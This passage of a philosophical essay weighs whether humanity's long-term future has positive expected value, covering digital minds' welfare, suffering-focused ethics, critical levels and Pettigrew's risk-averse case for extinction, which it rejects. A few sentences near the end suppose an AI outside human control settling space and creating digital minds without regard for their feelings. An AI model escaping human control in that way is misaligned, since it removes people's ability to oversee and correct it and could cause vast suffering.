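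One item on his list is a particular problem for people who think a good life has many ingredients. Suppose a very good life requires pleasure, freedom, friendship and understanding together, whereas intense pain is enough to make a life very bad. Then there are many more ways to create a bad life than a good one, and a civilisation that gets most things right could still produce little of value. Hedonists can reply that happiness may be as simple as suffering. Others can reply that people often achieve rare outcomes when they try to. Forethought gives the example of flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

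### Why digital minds could dominate the sum

Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the largest futures, given earlier, imply that digital minds could outnumber biological people by about a billion to one. Digital minds wouldn't need farmland or breathable air, and they could be easy to copy. If they can feel, their average welfare could determine whether total welfare is positive or negative, almost regardless of how human lives go.

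They also undermine the hope that most future beings will be able to look after themselves. Oppressed groups have often won rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Forethought points out that designers could create digital minds that never complain. Such minds might be intelligent enough to run an economy and still have no control over their own lives.

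Nobody knows what the welfare of digital minds would be by default. Evolution may have made pain especially strong in animals, but engineers wouldn't have to copy that feature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that creators with even slight moral concern would probably prefer their digital workers to have good lives. The creators would find it harder to act on that preference if suffering made the workers more productive, or if they didn't realise that the workers could feel.

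*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters. The median respondent gave a 73% chance that someone will eventually create a digital mind and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. Assuming the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation.

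The survey then asked whether the welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative on balance ten years after the first one. Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 67 participants, 52 answered. The median answer was 5.0 and the mean was 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Of those who answered, 20% (about ten people) expected a negative balance.

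The optimists among them expected developers to design for happiness, companies to find that contented systems work better, and digital minds to modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. The pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, assign them monotonous work and make them suffer during training. Other answers in the survey somewhat support the pessimists. The median estimate was that people will have created only 37% of digital minds on purpose, and it is hard for developers to design for happiness in minds they don't know they are creating. Respondents also broadly expected the public to underestimate how much these minds can feel.

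These results are weak evidence about the far future. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The question also covered only the first decade and only minds with a roughly human or greater capacity for welfare. That excludes the small, strange and politically powerless minds that Anthis expects to be numerous in the long run.

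### Futures that fall short and futures worse than nothing

A future can waste nearly all its potential and still be much better than extinction. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill rate futures on a scale where extinction with no morally valuable successor scores 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great" and argue that such futures are a narrow target.

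On the total view, a society of a hundred billion free and happy people living on or near Earth, with no war and very little animal suffering, can still achieve almost none of the possible value. Humanity could in principle reach 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of that value. A totalist would call the Earth-based society an enormous missed opportunity, but would still much prefer it to extinction.

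The same distinction applies to digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that if people own digital minds and treat them like any other software, the minds may be much worse off than they could have been. Whether such a future would also be worse than extinction depends on whether the minds' lives are above or below the neutral point.

When MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, he now puts it at 5 to 10%. Both figures are positive, so he thought the future would be good in expectation even before he raised his estimate.

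In one model of why most futures might fall short, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. No future in this model can score below zero, since none of the factors can be negative. But average welfare can be negative, in which case a vast civilisation that succeeds at everything except treating its members well could be far worse than one that never leaves Earth.

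## How to add up the possibilities and compare them with extinction

Suppose humanity survives and only three futures are possible. With invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | +100 | +30 |
| Barely good | 60% | +2 | +1.2 |
| Very bad | 10% | −100 | −10 |

The expected value is +21.2, and the most likely future hardly affects it. If we move probability from the barely good future to the very bad one, the expected value stays positive until the very bad future is about 31% likely.

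A critic can accept every probability in the table and still reject the total by arguing that bad futures deserve more weight. The total turns negative if the −100 outcome is given more than 3.12 times its current weight, because that outcome now contributes −10 and the others contribute a net 31.2.

Even that figure is too favorable to the optimists, because very good futures also contain suffering, and a consistent critic would give it extra weight wherever it occurs. Suppose the very good future has 120 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, the barely good one 12 and 10, and the very bad one 10 and 110. The net values are the same as before, but expected happiness is 44.2 and expected suffering is 23. The total now turns negative once suffering counts more than 1.92 times as much as happiness.

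### Why suffering might count for more

The worst suffering may be more intense than the best happiness. In that case −100 understates how bad the bad future is, and a totalist can lower the number without changing moral views. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit the researcher Carl Shulman with several evolutionary reasons to expect this in animals. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating does as much good. Animals also cut painful events short and prolong pleasant ones, so pain has to be stronger to teach as much in less time. Pleasure also has to fade, because otherwise an animal might never stop eating.

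For digital minds, which needn't inherit this bias, a lot depends on how much pleasure or pain a given amount of energy could produce in a mind designed for one or the other. If the amounts are equal, it is fair to pair +100 with −100. If the same energy can produce four times as much pain as pleasure, the total in the table is negative. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

Other critics object to adding happiness and suffering together. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius pointed out that the total view has an even less welcome implication than the repugnant conclusion. It ranks a world of any number of blissful people who never suffer below one in which a vast number of people live in torment, provided that the second world also contains enough lives barely above neutral. Doubling the weight of suffering doesn't help much, because doubling the number of barely good lives restores the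 result. Critics who find this implication intolerable therefore tend to conclude that no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering.

Mogensen explores an argument for that conclusion in another paper, *The Weight of Suffering*. The argument has two premises. The first is that some populations in agony are worse than any number of lives just below neutral. The second is that, for any happy population, adding it along with enough lives just below neutral would make the world worse. It follows that adding any happy population, however large, along with one of these populations in agony would also make the world worse.

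An ordinary totalist rejects the first assumption, because mild misery spread over enough lives can add up to any total. Others may reject the second. On what Mogensen calls lexical total utilitarianism, some goods, such as autonomy or understanding, outrank any quantity of minor pleasures and pains. A single excellent life could then outweigh any number of lives just below neutral. Mogensen suggests that this might answer people who think the suffering of broiler chickens makes human extinction desirable, but only if the chickens' lives are barely bad.

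Absolute weights also have awkward consequences. If no amount of happiness can outweigh an hour of torture, then a world of billions of blissful people is worse than an empty one as soon as one of them is tortured for an hour. Intuition is unreliable here. People may undervalue enormous amounts of happiness because they can't picture them, but evolution has also given people a motive to think life is worth its pain whether or not it is. Moderate weights are harder to dismiss than absolute ones, and a weight of two is enough to make the example negative.

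### What a critical level does to barely good lives

A critical level can turn the total negative without any special weight for suffering. Suppose the very good future contains 10 lives at a welfare of +10, the barely good one contains 20 lives at +0.1, and the very bad one contains 10 lives at −10 (each "life" could stand for a trillion). The table shows what happens as the critical level rises:

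| Critical level | Very good | Barely good | Very bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +2 | −100 | +21.2 |
| 1 | +90 | −18 | −110 | +5.2 |
| 2 | +80 | −38 | −120 | −10.8 |

The total reaches zero at a critical level of about 1.3. Most of the change comes from the barely good future, which has the most lives and previously had almost no effect on the total.

People who only suspect that there is a critical level face a similar problem. On a common approach to moral uncertainty that Mogensen describes, someone who assigns probability p to the total view and the rest to a view with critical level c should mostly act as if the critical level were (1 − p) × c. A 25% credence in a critical level of 6 gives an effective level of 1.5, enough to make the example negative. Uncertainty does less to lower the effective level, because hardly anyone defends a negative critical level,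 although average utilitarianism can behave like a view that has one.

Digital minds could make this matter a great deal. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy of emulated human brains in which copies that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. A totalist could welcome that future if the copies enjoy their brief lives, but Mogensen observes that it looks like a moral catastrophe on a critical-level view.

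### What would exist without humanity

None of these sums yet settles whether extinction would be worse, because they treat it as worth zero. The comparison a totalist needs is

value of avoiding extinction = value of survival − value of what follows extinction

Wild animals would outlive humanity in many scenarios, possibly until the brightening sun boils the seas in one to two billion years. If their lives are good on balance, this counts against human survival, because people displace them. Mogensen cites estimates that populations of land vertebrate species fell by 28% on average over about 40 years. If their lives are bad, the same decline counts in favour of human survival, as does the chance that people will one day improve life in the wild. But people might also take wildlife to other planets, which could multiply their suffering. On a critical-level view, animals with barely good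 lives make the world worse, and human extinction could leave more of them, so a high critical level doesn't automatically favour extinction.

Another civilisation might also take humanity's place after extinction. Suppose survival is worth −5, and extinction brings a 30% chance of a replacement civilisation worth −20 and otherwise an outcome worth 0. The expected value of extinction is then 0.3 × −20 = −6, so survival is better by 1 even though its own value is negative. Survival remains better as long as the chance of replacement is above 25%.

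Brauner and Grosse-Holz use this argument to move pessimists towards preventing extinction. They expect a replacement to be worse by our values, because the values we would hold after reflection probably depend in part on human culture and human brains, though several readers of their draft expected their own considered values not to depend on these. The argument gives optimists less reason to change their minds, and may even make preventing extinction seem less valuable to them. For example, if survival is worth +21.2 and there is a 30% chance that extinction would be followed by a replacement worth +10, avoiding extinction is worth only 18.2.

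The argument works only if the replacement is large as well as bad. Another species on Earth might take hundreds of millions of years to develop a civilisation, and would probably settle less of space because it started so late. A civilisation with goals alien to ours might also create few beings that matter morally. If the replacement is worth −10 instead of −20, survival is worse than extinction by 2.

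Replacement is much more likely if AI causes the extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think an AI outside human control would probably settle space, and might create many digital minds as tools without caring how they feel. They conclude that even pessimists have reason to prevent extinction by AI. This is plausible but not certain, because an indifferent AI might be less interested than people in spreading life. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no such successor, so a pessimist could reasonably care about preventing extinction by AI but not by a pandemic.

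Survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a rough estimate, which they call "wild guesses":

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings that matter morally.
- If it does, altruists spend 25% of their resources on reducing what is bad there.
- People spend 40 times as much on altruism as on deliberate harm.

Deliberate harm then takes up about 2.5% of these resources and relieving existing suffering about 5%, so survival reduces suffering overall. The result reverses if altruists outspend malicious people by less than 20 to one. A more serious problem is that the estimate counts only the new suffering that people cause on purpose, so it would leave out factory farming.

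### Leaving the decision to later people

If nobody can tell today whether the future will be good, that is a reason to survive and let wiser descendants decide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assess one form of this option value, the chance that later people will choose not to settle space if they discover that doing so would be bad.

People able and willing to make that choice would probably have created a fairly good future anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with four equally likely cases:

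| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| A suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| A balanced view is right | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. Good agents would refrain from settling space in the case worth −10, so that case would be worth 0 and the average would rise to −1.25. Indifferent agents would settle space in both of their cases, including the one worth −100. The option to refrain is therefore worth 2.5. It would be worth 28.75 if somebody could reliably prevent every bad outcome.

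In a fuller model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put a 90% chance on the future's value lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and found an option value of 0.07. If that range describes a bell curve centred on zero, being able to cancel every bad future would be worth about 0.22, so 0.07 is small but not trivial. It could change the conclusion of someone whose estimate is close to zero, but it is too small to make a strongly negative estimate positive.

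The option is worth more to people whose doubts are mainly moral, since later generations may have thought harder about ethics, and much less to people who mainly fear that later generations won't care.

### When even the sign is unknown

Forecasters of politics and economics do little better than chance beyond five or ten years, and the long-term future may last for millions. *Axiological Cluelessness* considers the possibility that we know nothing about whether such a future would be good. For every utopia there would then be an equally plausible dystopia, so the expected value of the long-term future would be zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive at the time. But on most of the paper's estimates, spending to prevent extinction from biological threats would save fewer years of life per dollar than the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about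 $100.

The usual objection is that treating ignorance as equal odds leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a cube's side is between 0 and 2 metres could spread the probability evenly over side lengths or over volumes. The side has a 50% chance of being under 1 metre on the first method, but only a 12.5% chance on the second. *Axiological Cluelessness* replies that good and bad futures come in exact pairs, so there is only one natural way to divide the probability. This reply assumes that a utopia and its mirror image are equally plausible, which MacAskill denies. They are not equally plausible if people aim at good outcomes far more often than at bad ones.

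The paper finds that if 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake, a 50.1% chance of a good future is enough to make preventing biological extinction competitive with the best health charities. A simpler calculation shows why such a small departure from equal odds matters. If each of those years is worth either +1 or −1, a 50.1% chance of +1 gives an expected value of 20 trillion years of good life. Under the paper's assumptions, that is about 50 times the remaining years of life of everyone alive today.

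The paper treats this as a sign that the case for preventing extinction is robust. But a 49.9% chance gives an expected value of minus 20 trillion, and nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish 49.9% from 50.1%. Anyone who thinks that both figures are reasonable, and that there is no reason to prefer a number in between, has no single expected value to act on.

### Whether caution favours extinction

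Maximising expected value means treating a gamble as exactly as good as its average result. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, asks what happens if we are allowed to be more cautious. His model measures value in years of extremely happy human life:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
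| Mediocre, or happy but short | about 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

The expected value is about +10¹⁴, because the happy long future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one. Pettigrew then applies philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He ranks the futures from worst to best, takes the probability of doing at least as well as each one, and raises that probability to a power k. A future's weight is its result minus the result for the next better future. If k is 1, the weights are ordinary probabilities.

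If k is 2, the weight of the long happy future drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, while the weight of the long miserable future roughly doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about −2 × 10¹², which is worse than extinction. Pettigrew reports that any k above 1.5 favours hastening extinction. A k of 1.5 is only moderately cautious: a birdwatcher with that k would consider an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as good as seeing 35 for certain.

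Pettigrew also argues that even people who like risk should be cautious on behalf of others. If some climbers roped together would rather turn back than risk serious injury, their leader should probably turn back. He is agnostic about the conclusion, since many readers will take it as a reason to reject the total view or the idea that only consequences matter.

Mogensen replies that extinction is a gamble too. Animals may suffer or flourish after us, and an AI may take over. There may also be enormous amounts of happiness or misery elsewhere in the universe, in which case events on Earth will rarely determine whether the overall outcome is among the worst. The extra weight on bad outcomes then makes much less difference to choices about Earth. When Mogensen adds a 20% chance of 10²⁵ units of welfare elsewhere and a 20% chance of −10²⁵ to Pettigrew's model, survival comes out better than extinction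 for every whole-number k up to 21. The theory of risk that Pettigrew uses has the odd result that the case for human survival depends on aliens.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) offer a more practical reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. Someone desperate to avoid a long miserable future would do better to make long futures less miserable, for instance by working against permanent totalitarianism. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as building weapons for a great war, would probably also raise the risk of misery for the survivors. And the climbing example may show only that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent.

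### Practical consequences

William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell proposed a simple model in 2025 that multiplies the chance of survival by how well things go if humanity survives:

expected value = survival × flourishing

Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and flourishing if we survive is 10% of what it could be, the top of the range MacAskill now gives. The future's expected value is then 0.08, where 1 is certain survival with full flourishing. Making survival certain would add 0.02, while achieving full flourishing would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Adding one percentage point to flourishing does eight times as much good as adding one to survival. These figures don't show which is easier to achieve.

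If flourishing is negative, raising the chance of survival makes the total worse, but raising flourishing still makes it better. Efforts to improve the future are therefore a safer bet for anyone unsure of the sign. The model also treats extinction as worth zero. If R is the value of whatever follows extinction, the full formula is

expected value = survival × flourishing + (1 − survival) × R

and a higher chance of survival helps whenever flourishing is greater than R, even if both are negative.

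In practice the two goals overlap. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that most threats that could cause extinction, such as pandemics and nuclear war, are much more likely to cause a catastrophe that people survive. Such a catastrophe could leave the survivors with worse values or a reckless arms race. They roughly estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes adds half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. That gives people who doubt the value of survival some reason to support work on reducing these threats.

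A negative estimate doesn't justify trying to cause extinction. Judging that one outcome contains less suffering than another doesn't give anyone the right to kill people to bring it about. The estimate could easily be wrong, for the reasons above, and extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake. An attempt would also probably leave survivors in the kind of violent, distrustful world that pessimists fear most.

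The best-known suffering-focused writers don't recommend it either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote three of them. The philosopher David Pearce thinks it is ethically fruitless to contemplate destroying civilisation, because only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals. Lukas Gloor considers most work against extinction unpromising from a suffering-focused point of view, except for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Brian Tomasik no longer supports reducing extinction risks unrelated to AI, and advises people who share his values to work on "more clearly beneficial suffering-reduction projects".
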